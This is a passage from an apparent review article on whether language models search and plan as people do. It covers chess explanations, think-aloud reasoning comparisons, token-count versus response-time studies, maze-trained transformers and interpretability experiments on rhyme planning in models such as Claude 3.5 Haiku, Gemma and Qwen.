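Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median for grandmasters in fast online games. A language model can evidently learn from the results of looking ahead. But the rise doesn't measure the effect of value backup alone, because the Stockfish engine also corrected the process. It supplied a good move when all three candidates were mistakes, and the researchers threw out merged explanations whose line of play it rated worse than the original.

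It is also unclear whether QUEEN's explanations determine its moves. The Leela network inside it plays at a nearly superhuman level without any search, so QUEEN could take a good move from the network and then justify it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, so it isn't simply copying. But the choice among good moves hardly matters in these positions, and nobody edited the explanations to see whether the moves changed.

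The same study tested much newer general-purpose models than the four-in-a-row tournament did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol considered an average of 23.8 plies per explanation. That figure counts plies across all the lines it discussed, so it doesn't measure search depth. On 1,000 chess puzzles, the model's first move avoided a serious mistake 81.9% of the time, and its whole predicted line did so 65.1% of the time. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82.5% and 66.9%. Many of these puzzles require a sacrifice that helps only later, so a player who just counted pieces after one move would do badly.

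Accurate first moves could come from search or from recognising familiar patterns, as in the searchless chess networks. The gap between the two figures is more informative. When Sol's first move was sound, its line contained a later mistake about one time in five, and almost three times in ten in ordinary positions. In those cases Sol found a good move without a correct account of where it leads. However, these lines were explanations written for a reader, not the reasoning that came before them. If Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro show only summaries of that reasoning, as their predecessors in the tournament did, outside researchers cannot extract the models' search trees.

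## Do people and models organise reasoning and spend effort alike?

Search trees are easy to extract from reasoning about four-in-a-row because almost every thought concerns a particular move. Reasoning about most other problems is harder to divide into such units, so researchers compare people and models by coarser measures. Some studies compare how people and models organise their reasoning, for example whether they break a problem into parts or go back when a step fails. Others compare effort by testing whether a model writes more about the problems that take people longer.

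### Thinking aloud, on both sides

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same 30 problems. Ten were story problems involving a calculation, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were case analyses with no single right answer. One diagnosis problem is about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. The researchers recruited 240 people online, who each thought aloud while working through up to 13 problems. After discarding recordings with no attempt at reasoning, the researchers had 1,346 transcripts from 236 people. They also collected one trace per problem from each of 15 open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

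GPT-4.1 then searched every transcript and trace for 28 elements of reasoning taken from cognitive science. It marked the passages where each element appeared and scored the element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. *Decomposition* means dividing a problem into parts and combining the partial solutions, and *backtracking* means returning to an earlier step to correct it. Self-monitoring includes *verification*, which checks a single step, *evaluation*, which judges whether the reasoning as a whole is making progress, and *self-awareness*, which covers remarks about what the reasoner knows or is good at.

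Longer texts contain more of everything, so the researchers adjusted each score $s$ for the number of words $w$:

$$s'=s\times\frac{\log 368}{\log w}$$

The median text had 368 words. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a model trace of typical length (475 words) and 2.04 in a typical human transcript (326 words). The researchers refined GPT-4.1's instructions using human labels for 18 pilot participants, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4.1's final labels agreed with a person's.

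Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more frequent there. But only 38% of the human transcripts reached a correct answer, while the paper's averages imply that about 80% of the models' traces did. The overall comparison is therefore largely between people who failed and models that succeeded. The averages for correct answers alone look somewhat different:

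| Element | People, all | Models, all | People, correct | Models, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Decomposition | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 1.62 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Verification | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Evaluation | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

When only correct responses are compared, most of the gap between people and models in forward reasoning disappears, and the gap in decomposition shrinks. The gaps in verification and evaluation barely change, and the gap in backtracking grows. Self-awareness, which the paper presents as a human strength, is slightly higher in the models. Li, Kargupta and colleagues don't report significance tests for these comparisons, so the small gaps could be noise.

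The label "correct" also needs care because, for problems without an answer key, GPT-4.1 marked a response correct if it rated it at least as good as one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A sensible spoken answer about a friend's texting habits could easily be rated below a polished written one. Choosing human transcripts this way may favour those that resemble a model's, making the two groups look more alike. Speech adds another difference, because people tend not to mention steps they have practised often.

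The clearest difference is that self-monitoring varies more with the type of problem in models than in people. From story problems to case analyses, the verification score fell by 0.76 in models and 0.16 in people, and evaluation fell by 0.72 in models and 0.08 in people. Self-awareness fell in models but rose slightly in people. These figures include wrong answers. The researchers suggest that models check their work mainly where an answer can be recomputed, which would fit training that rewards answers a program can verify.

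Incoherent reasoning also tends to be a much weaker sign of error in models than in people. The logical coherence score was 1.81 in correct human transcripts and 1.02 in incorrect ones, whereas in models it fell by less than 0.2 from correct to incorrect traces.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also compared the order of elements, and found that the sequences most associated with success in people and in models shared five of their seven elements. They think the problems may demand these shared elements of any reasoner, which would make the similarity a case of convergence. None of this compares plan search directly, because a backtracking score shows that a reasoner went back, but not how far ahead it had looked or why it abandoned the branch.

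### A scheme from mathematics education

A coding scheme other than the 28 elements might give a different result. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld studied videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud and divided their work into episodes, such as analysing a problem, planning, exploring and verifying. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan et al., 2025) applied this scheme to 15 models solving 100 mathematics problems. GPT-5 gave each of the 410,991 sentences one of eight labels: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor or answer. On 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled, it chose the same label 86% of the time.

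*Explore* is the label closest to search. It covers tentative attempts, often marked by words like "maybe" or "suspect", while *implement* covers carrying out an approach already chosen. Qwen-3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning, and its output differs between the two modes in the mix of these activities as well as in length. Without extended reasoning, the model spent 66% of its tokens on implementing and 1% on exploring. With it, implementing fell to 37%, exploring rose to 12%, and verifying rose from 3% to 11%.

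After exploring, models more often monitored their progress or analysed the problem again in correct solutions, whereas in incorrect ones they tended to carry on with the calculation or stop early. This is compatible with models abandoning bad branches, but the correct solutions may come from easier problems, where mistakes are also easier to notice.

The corpus contains only models' traces, so it cannot show whether people divide their time in the same way. Labelling the 1,346 think-aloud transcripts with Schoenfeld's episodes would help answer that, especially since he developed the scheme from human speech. The comparison would also need complete model traces. OpenAI's o3-mini hides its reasoning, and only 1% of the text it does show counts as exploring.

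### Tokens and seconds

Effort is easier to measure than organisation because measuring it requires no labels. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces with the time people took on the same problems. The seven tasks were arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, inferring relations such as who is taller than whom, intuitive judgments about causes, and ARC visual puzzles.

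*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between models' trace length and people's response time averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 between tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) adds that the original study replicated the finding with five other open models, and that the correlation was 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning.

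A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The figure of 0.97 is more striking but rests on only seven averages. Neither compares *amounts* of thinking. Hu and Wang calculate the correlation within a task as

$$r=\text{Corr}(\log C_i,\ \log RT_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the number of tokens in the trace for problem $i$ and $RT_i$ is people's average response time. Suppose three problems take people 5, 10 and 20 seconds. A model that writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens has a correlation of 1, and so does a model that writes ten times as much on each.

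### The dispute in PNAS

Three objections followed in the same journal, *PNAS*, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. (Hu and Wang summarise the exchange, and Yueqing Hu wrote one of the objections.)

Marin Dujmović used an analogy between birds and cars to argue that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues answered that the correlation is still worth explaining, and placed it at a "rational" level instead of an algorithmic one. They claim that people and models both spend more effort on problems that require more, but not that the two take the same steps. The two sides therefore largely agree on plan search.

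Hu objected that a trace might be unfaithful, helping a model produce the right text later without representing the computation that leads to its answer. The reply was that the length of a trace, like the length of a person's spoken report, can track the effort of thinking even if the content is unfaithful. This seems right for the correlation, but it also means that the correlation cannot show what computation the tokens reflect.

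Ivan Vankov and colleagues made the most concrete objection. They varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found that this barely affected its accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They concluded that models may have learned to be wordy and may not adjust their effort to the problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and get longer as arithmetic problems get harder in several ways.

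### Changing the budget

Hu and Wang followed this up by testing two GPT-OSS models, which have low, medium and high reasoning effort settings, on the original tasks except the ARC puzzles. The correlation with response times should rise with effort if extra computation made models more human-like, or peak in the middle if people corresponded to some moderate level of effort.

The average correlation was about 0.51 at every setting, although correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. The Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by a little over two to one, which is inconclusive by the usual standards.

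The larger problem is that the effort setting hardly changed the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost exactly as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang state in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the manipulation failed, and it largely did. They nevertheless argue that a coincidental correlation would not survive an intervention. But this intervention left the traces nearly unchanged, so the correlation's survival is weak evidence against coincidence.

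They interpret the effort setting as a limit on how much a model may write, and think training has already fixed how much it does write on each problem. Such a limit makes little difference when the model writes much less than it allows. That interpretation may be true of these tasks, but it can't fully explain the setting's effects, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger search trees at high effort than at medium effort in four-in-a-row. Arthur also found that high effort raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on the hardest third of his problems from 54% to 69%.

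Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful. They compared harder and easier sums, such as those with and without carrying, or with three numbers instead of two. The models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, though this is closer to 16 independent checks than 48, because each comparison appears at three effort settings that barely differ. Carrying significantly slowed people down only when the sums were written in numerals rather than words, and it significantly lengthened GPT-OSS-120B's traces only for numerals too. A general habit of wordiness wouldn't produce this pattern, but any procedure that writes out intermediate steps will write more when there are more of them.

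### Guessing at explanations

A model might also learn which problems *look* hard. For example, it could write more whenever it is given a form of syllogism that is notoriously difficult. Arthur therefore used abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence), where the form of a question doesn't indicate how hard it is. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The second is correct.

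There were 160 of these items, and each of the 120 participants answered 40. Longer items took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67 between length and time. Longer items could also lead models to write more, so Arthur used partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that length explains:

$$r_{TH\cdot L}=\frac{r_{TH}-r_{TL}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TL}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}}$$

The observed correlation between human response time and problem length is 0.67. If the number of tokens correlated at 0.5 with both, the partial correlation between tokens and response time, controlling for length, would be about 0.26, so length would account for much of the apparent agreement.

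After this correction, all seven reasoning models still correlated with people's times, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, so problem length can't explain the whole effect. People's times are noisy, which limits how well any model could predict them. The best model accounted for about 35% of the predictable variation.

It is less clear that reasoning training produced the agreement. Arthur asked DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, to think step by step, and it reached a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3, reached 0.33, but the difference was not significant. Single traces are also noisy. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, sampled with some randomness, raised its correlation from 0.41 to about 0.55. Earlier studies that used one trace per problem may therefore have underestimated the agreement.

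Arthur argues that difficulty in this task comes only from searching over what each hypothesis would explain. But a model could also write more because it is unsure, without searching over anything. Centaur's uncertainty predicted people's response times, even though Centaur spends no longer on hard choices than on easy ones. Some items may also be ambiguous, which could slow people down and lengthen a model's trace for different reasons. On the items that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, people were right 47.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

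### Search traces that lose track of the problem

The evidence against treating length as effort comes from *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), which used a much smaller and more controlled system, a transformer trained from scratch to solve mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. It learned from 500,000 examples, each with a record of how the A* algorithm had solved the maze. A* is a best-first search that extends the route with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The number of operations A* needs measures exactly how hard a maze is for that algorithm.

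On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and the length of its traces visibly rose with the length of A*'s. That relationship disappeared on mazes built by a quite different method. The model solved 5 of 100 grids with no walls, where it only had to walk to the goal. On some of the easiest of these grids, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

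Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it requires. They show the results as scatter plots without giving correlations, so the strength of the relationship is hard to compare with other studies. Their model learned purely by imitation, with no language training or reinforcement learning, and it failed on most of the problems where its traces ran longest. The results therefore don't refute the findings for DeepSeek-R1, but they do demonstrate that a system can write in the exact format of a search while the length of its text has little to do with how much search the problem needs.

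Imitation may be part of the explanation. In another study, which Hu and Wang describe, Hu and colleagues tested models trained to copy the traces of reasoning models. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for those trained on their traces.

The maze results also suggest that familiarity could produce some of the correlation between people and models, regardless of how either handles hard problems. People, too, are slower with unfamiliar problems. If a problem is common in everyday life and in training text, people may solve it quickly and models may answer it briefly because both have seen many like it.

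### Judging games before playing them

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge games, whereas the tasks so far all ask for a solution. The models judged the 121 board games from the team's earlier study of newcomers, before playing any of them. One question was how fair each game is, measured by the first player's expected payoff. If the first player wins 30% of the time, loses 50% and draws the rest, the payoff is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$. The other question was how much fun the game would be, with no definition of fun. More than 450 people took part, about 20 for each game and question, and each model answered every question 20 times.

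When judging fairness, models that gave immediate answers agreed with one another more than with people, even when different companies had built them. Reasoning models came much closer to people's judgments, but among OpenAI's models, the match improved from GPT-4 to o1 and o3, then worsened with GPT-5.

Across the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the payoff under perfect play, people's average judgments explained 62% of the variation in that payoff, o3's explained 71% and GPT-5's 82%. A model that judges more accurately than people has to disagree with them where they are wrong. The researchers also found it harder to get GPT-5 to judge like a novice than to get o3 to judge like an expert. As models get better at a task, they can therefore become more human-like at first and then less so.

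Similar judgments need not come from similar thinking. Newcomers' judgments fit a model that simulates a few short-sighted games. Collins and colleagues note that o3's answers resembled that model's output, while GPT-5's resembled the output of a deeper search program. Both may simulate play, but their full traces are hidden. DeepSeek-R1's open traces contain relatively little simulated play. R1 more often compared a game with a familiar one or tried to calculate the payoff directly.

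When judging how fun a game is, reasoning models again tended to be closer to people, but more advanced models were not reliably closer than less advanced ones. Most models' written reasoning nearly always mentioned strategic richness and challenge. The models differed more in how often they mentioned whether a game was balanced, which DeepSeek-R1 did in 86% of its traces and GPT-4 in 56%.

On both questions, the amount of reasoning varied widely and unpredictably between models and games. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that models are poor at deciding how much thought a question needs. This is compatible with the correlations with response times, since varying token counts could still track people's times. But it makes it risky to assume that the agreement found with syllogisms and sums extends to open-ended judgments.

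### Why similar effort doesn't imply similar search

Two very different algorithms can both take longer on harder problems. Take a walker who faces three turns at each junction. One way to plan is to examine every route to the end. Another is to compare only the three next streets at each junction and never look further:

| Junctions | Routes examined by full search | Streets compared by a myopic walker |
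|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 12 |
| 5 | 243 | 15 |

The logarithms of these two columns have a correlation of 0.99. If people did what one column describes and a model did what the other describes, the usual analysis would find almost perfect agreement in effort. This matters because Chen and colleagues reported myopic choice in four-in-a-row.

The two columns grow at different rates. Adding a fifth junction triples the work of full search but increases the myopic walker's by only a quarter. An effort study could therefore compare these growth rates, provided it first separates the tokens spent considering options from the rest. In the mathematics study by Li, Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 spent only 9% of its tokens exploring, so its total token count mostly reflects other activity.

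Testing for pruning requires a different comparison, between a river with no bridge that lies beyond a turn at the first junction and one that blocks a turn at the last. A planner who prunes saves far more work when the river comes early. Full search and the myopic walker do the same amount of work in both cases, so only a planner who prunes should take less time over the early river.

A stronger test would vary the number of options, the number of steps and the position of such dead ends separately, while keeping the text the same length. It would also present the same tree in familiar and unfamiliar wording, to find out how much of the effort comes from novelty alone. It would need limits that people and models run into, such as a few seconds per problem for people and a cut-off partway through the trace for models. If both searched in the same way, they should leave the same options unexamined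 when time or space runs out, and make wrong choices on the same problems.

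## Do models choose among plans before they write?

Choices, written trees and token counts all come from a model's output, so they could easily miss an answer the model settled on before writing the first word of a trace. With open models, researchers can examine and change the activations directly. Most of this work looks for *latent planning*, in which a model represents a later word before writing it and that representation affects the text in between. Rhyming couplets are a common test because the first line sets the rhyme before the model starts the second.

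### Four ways to look inside

A *probe* is a small program that tries to read something from a network's activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the activations at the end of its first line. If $\mathbf h$ is the list of activations at one position in one layer, the probe computes

$$p=\text{softmax}(W\mathbf h+\mathbf b),$$

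which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. Training adjusts $W$ and $\mathbf b$ to make the right word more probable. If the probe then works on new couplets, the activations contain information about the later word, in a form simple enough for the probe to read.

If a probe can predict a later word from a model's activations, that doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "fright". At the line break, the model may copy some information about "fright" just because the word is recent. A probe can learn that "fright" often leads to "night" and predict the end of the second line, even if the model never uses the copy. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler example. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many numbers ahead, but writing the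 list takes no planning.

*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two prompts and copy activations from one run into the other. In one of Ma and Rui's pairs, the first line ends in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. When they copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, the model finished the couplet with "someone would appear". The copied activations must have carried something that determines the rhyme. Activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never had this effect, so general disruption doesn't explain it. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information at another position.

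*Steering* adds something to the activations instead of replacing them. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, averaged the activations at the end of many lines from two rhyme families and used the difference:

$$\mathbf v=1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{pain}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{sick}})$$

Imagine a network with only two activations at each position. If they average (3, 1) for lines that rhyme with "pain" and (1, 2) for lines that rhyme with "sick", then $\mathbf v=(3,-1.5)$ is 1.5 times the difference, and adding it to a "sick" line should push the model towards "pain" rhymes. If it does, changing the activations in this direction at this position is enough to change the output. The model may still not rely on that direction in ordinary use, especially if the push must be strong enough to produce activations that never occur naturally.

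*Circuit tracing* is the most ambitious method because it tries to follow the computation from prompt to output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute contains 30 million *features*, which are mostly inactive at any given moment and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph showing which features increased the activity of which others.

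The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or boost the same features in Haiku itself and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are among those successes.

### Rabbit or habit

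Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end the next line. The researchers had expected Haiku to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

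They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, which made Haiku much more likely to end the line with "habit", as in a line that Maar and colleagues quote, "His hunger was a powerful habit." The middle of the line changed too. In the original, the "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a starving animal, but the altered line has no comparison. Boosting a "green" feature found in a different poem could make Haiku end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. These interventions had an effect only at the line break.

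Lindsey and colleagues injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. A poem about moonlight originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to carry the word's meaning at least as much as the word itself.

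This is good evidence of latent planning, because Haiku represented a later word, the representation caused it to write that word, and it adapted the rest of the line to fit. How often Haiku plans this way is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied, and they can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan in the other poems or their tool missed the features. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment because Haiku's weights are not public.

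### Do other models plan their rhymes?

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers counted a feature as planning only if it pointed towards a later word. Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next token and at least one token between that and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. No feature in Gemma met these criteria. Its features for "habit" mattered only just before it wrote the word, so it improvised the rhyme.

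The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues tested it on 60 short Python problems that it could solve and were able to classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one case of planning, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing the number 1 towards the end of the line. After the model had written "sorted(marks", a feature for that 1 was already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and so left out the sorting rule.

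Another of their cases is less convincing. They trace the plan for the "2" in a formula that includes $n+2$ back to the word "find" in the prompt. The prompts open with a phrase like "Write a function to", so "find" presumably comes before the prompt names the formula. A language model's activations at a word depend only on that word and the text before it, so the model could hardly have planned the formula at "find". Suppressing the feature did change the program, but perhaps by disturbing something else the model needed.

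Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it does both *forward planning*, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and *backward planning*, in which the same representation causes the model to write text that prepares for the word. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and this might cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

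The simplest test has the model continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", the model must already represent the noun that follows, "accountant". When the right article was "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest models always chose "a". When a model correctly chose "an", switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When a model wrongly chose "a", multiplying the activity of those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The same changes made almost no difference when the right article was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

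Smaller models can fail at such tasks even when they can work out the later word. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they could calculate that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog".

In couplets, the Qwen models produced rhymes differently from Haiku. The larger ones started the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that signal the end of a line of verse made them retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. The 14-billion-parameter model still showed forward planning. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound at the end of the first line, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of 60%.

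To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second line written under this change and from the one written without it. The model, still steered towards the new rhyme, was equally likely to end either line with it, so the altered line didn't lead up to the rhyme any better than the original. In a minority of couplets, they found features that seem to be used for planning a short phrase, such as "in the night", but not a whole line.

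Ma and Rui compared 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme word at the line break much better than at the first word of the next line. Patching gave a very different picture:

| Model | Switched rhyme after patching the first line's last word | Switched rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
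| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on the line break to rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, the information that determined the rhyme moved from the last word before the line break to the line break itself. Five *attention heads*, components that move information between positions, carried most of it. Patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for patching everything at the line break in the most effective layer.

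These figures come from just five pairs of prompts. The prompts included the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment shows where the model gets its rhyme, but not whether it composes the whole line to fit that rhyme.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models as small as 1 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line reliably changed the second line's rhyme in all but the models weakest at rhyming, and often changed the rest of the second line too. For example, steering changed Gemma-2-9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

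The studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. The steering worked at the last word of the first line, and Ma and Rui found that patching also works there in almost every model with at least 3 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues count this as planning, but a model that looks back at "fright" only when producing the rhyme would respond the same way without having chosen any word beforehand.

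The studies also use different tests of backward planning. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. A shared topic could explain some of this effect. If the first line ends in "night", the second may well mention the moon, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model never planned a rhyme.

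Hanna and Ameisen compare two lines written in response to the same first line, which makes topic less of a problem. But their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them, so their intervention may have been too weak to reveal all the planning.

Size evidently helps but isn't enough, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the line break while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did. Training may matter too. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training a model always sees the correct earlier words, so if it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" and the model doesn't have to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, which they suggest could put more pressure on it to plan. They did not test this, and none of these studies examined a large reasoning model trained that way.

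### How far ahead, and along how many branches?

A rhyme is a single word about eight tokens away. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied how far ahead a model's computation extends and whether it covers more than one possible continuation. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks, compressed large blocks of activations into a limited set of codes, and measured the mutual information between codes:

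$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing code $A$ doesn't help predict code $B$. If each code has two equally likely values and the codes always match, it is $\log 2$, or one bit.

When models continued sentences in an artificial grammar, their activations before they started writing carried about a fifth as much information about the decision ten tokens later as about the first decision. But when the models had to find a path through a random network of numbered points, the early activations on the shorter paths carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backwards from the goal. They also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the listed connections leave less doubt about the last point.

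Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. On short paths, the early activations of a model with standard training carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it didn't take as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 on short paths and 1.8 on longer ones.

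These models therefore retain information about a path they don't write, so this result is more relevant to search than most of the work on rhymes. But the evidence is purely correlational. A network that marked every point from which the goal is reachable would carry information about both paths without comparing them. A more direct test would be to change the activations for one path and see whether the model switches to the other.

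In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for paragraph-length plans. They took the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a paragraph break, inserted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt, and had it generate text. They also trained a separate decoder to turn the activations into text. They then measured how similar in meaning the results were to the paragraph the original model wrote. The copy's paragraphs scored 0.43 and the decoder's scored 0.55. Paragraphs generated from a blank prompt scored 0.20, and those generated from the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. By this measure, the activations at the break predict the next paragraph about as well as its first five tokens do.

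Decoding recovered much less about whole documents. Outlines decoded at the start of a response matched its general subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details with it. Plans also seem to form late. In a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, text generated from activations just before a paragraph break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next topic, compared with 0.48 for text generated from activations at the break itself.

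Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as having decodable information about later text, a definition Hanna and Ameisen reject. Inserting activations into a blank prompt shows that the model can write from them, but the experimenters controlled the paragraphs' topics. If a prompt asks for a paragraph on housework and then one on monster trucks, a model that represents monster trucks at the break between them may be retaining the instruction rather than choosing a plan.

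A plan present at the start may also change as the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a model is less certain how to continue a person's text than its own. It therefore starts from its general expectations and settles on a better plan as its own words accumulate. They express this using Bayes' rule,

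$$P(s\mid I)\propto P(I\mid s)\,P(s),$$

where $s$ is a possible continuation and $I$ is the text so far. At first the text gives weak guidance, so the prior $P(s)$ dominates. Later, the text so far counts for more.

In their first experiment, Yan and colleagues had two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, write lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. They predicted each number from the model's activations about three numbers earlier. The predictions improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for the Llama model and almost all of it for the Qwen model. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models kept more closely to their plans as the list grew.

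A simpler explanation is that the models were set to always write the most probable token, which often makes models repeat themselves. Once a list starts repeating a pattern such as 0, 2, 4, 6, its later numbers become easy to predict. Yan and colleagues did not change any activations to rule this out.

In the second experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers and had to continue the list. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Llama continued a list it had written itself, its first number averaged 9.4. That fits the theory, but with true means of 30 and −30, Llama's first number was further off when it continued its own list, and none of Qwen's differences between the two conditions was significant. Still, the possibility that plans shift is a reason not to judge a model's planning from a single probe at the start of its answer.

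### A target is not yet a search

Latent planning, as these studies define it, requires only a target. The woman walking to the station has a target, the platform, which may affect every turn she takes, but she is searching only if she also compares routes.

Haiku's couplet comes closer to search than that, because it involved two candidate words. But a language model gives many words some probability at every step, so having alternatives is not unusual. If Haiku had represented how a line ending in each word would go and chosen "rabbit" because it led to the better line, that would be search. Haiku may instead have favoured "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments show that the chosen word shapes the line, but they don't show that Haiku chose the word based on how the line would turn out.

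Similarly, Nainani and colleagues found competing targets in the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning. While writing the formula that should contain $n+2$, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign. It followed the minus sign to a wrong formula, and suppressing that feature led it to the right one. The model had alternatives and selected one, but the stronger feature may have won without any evaluation of where it led. (This is also the formula for which the timing of the plan is doubtful.)

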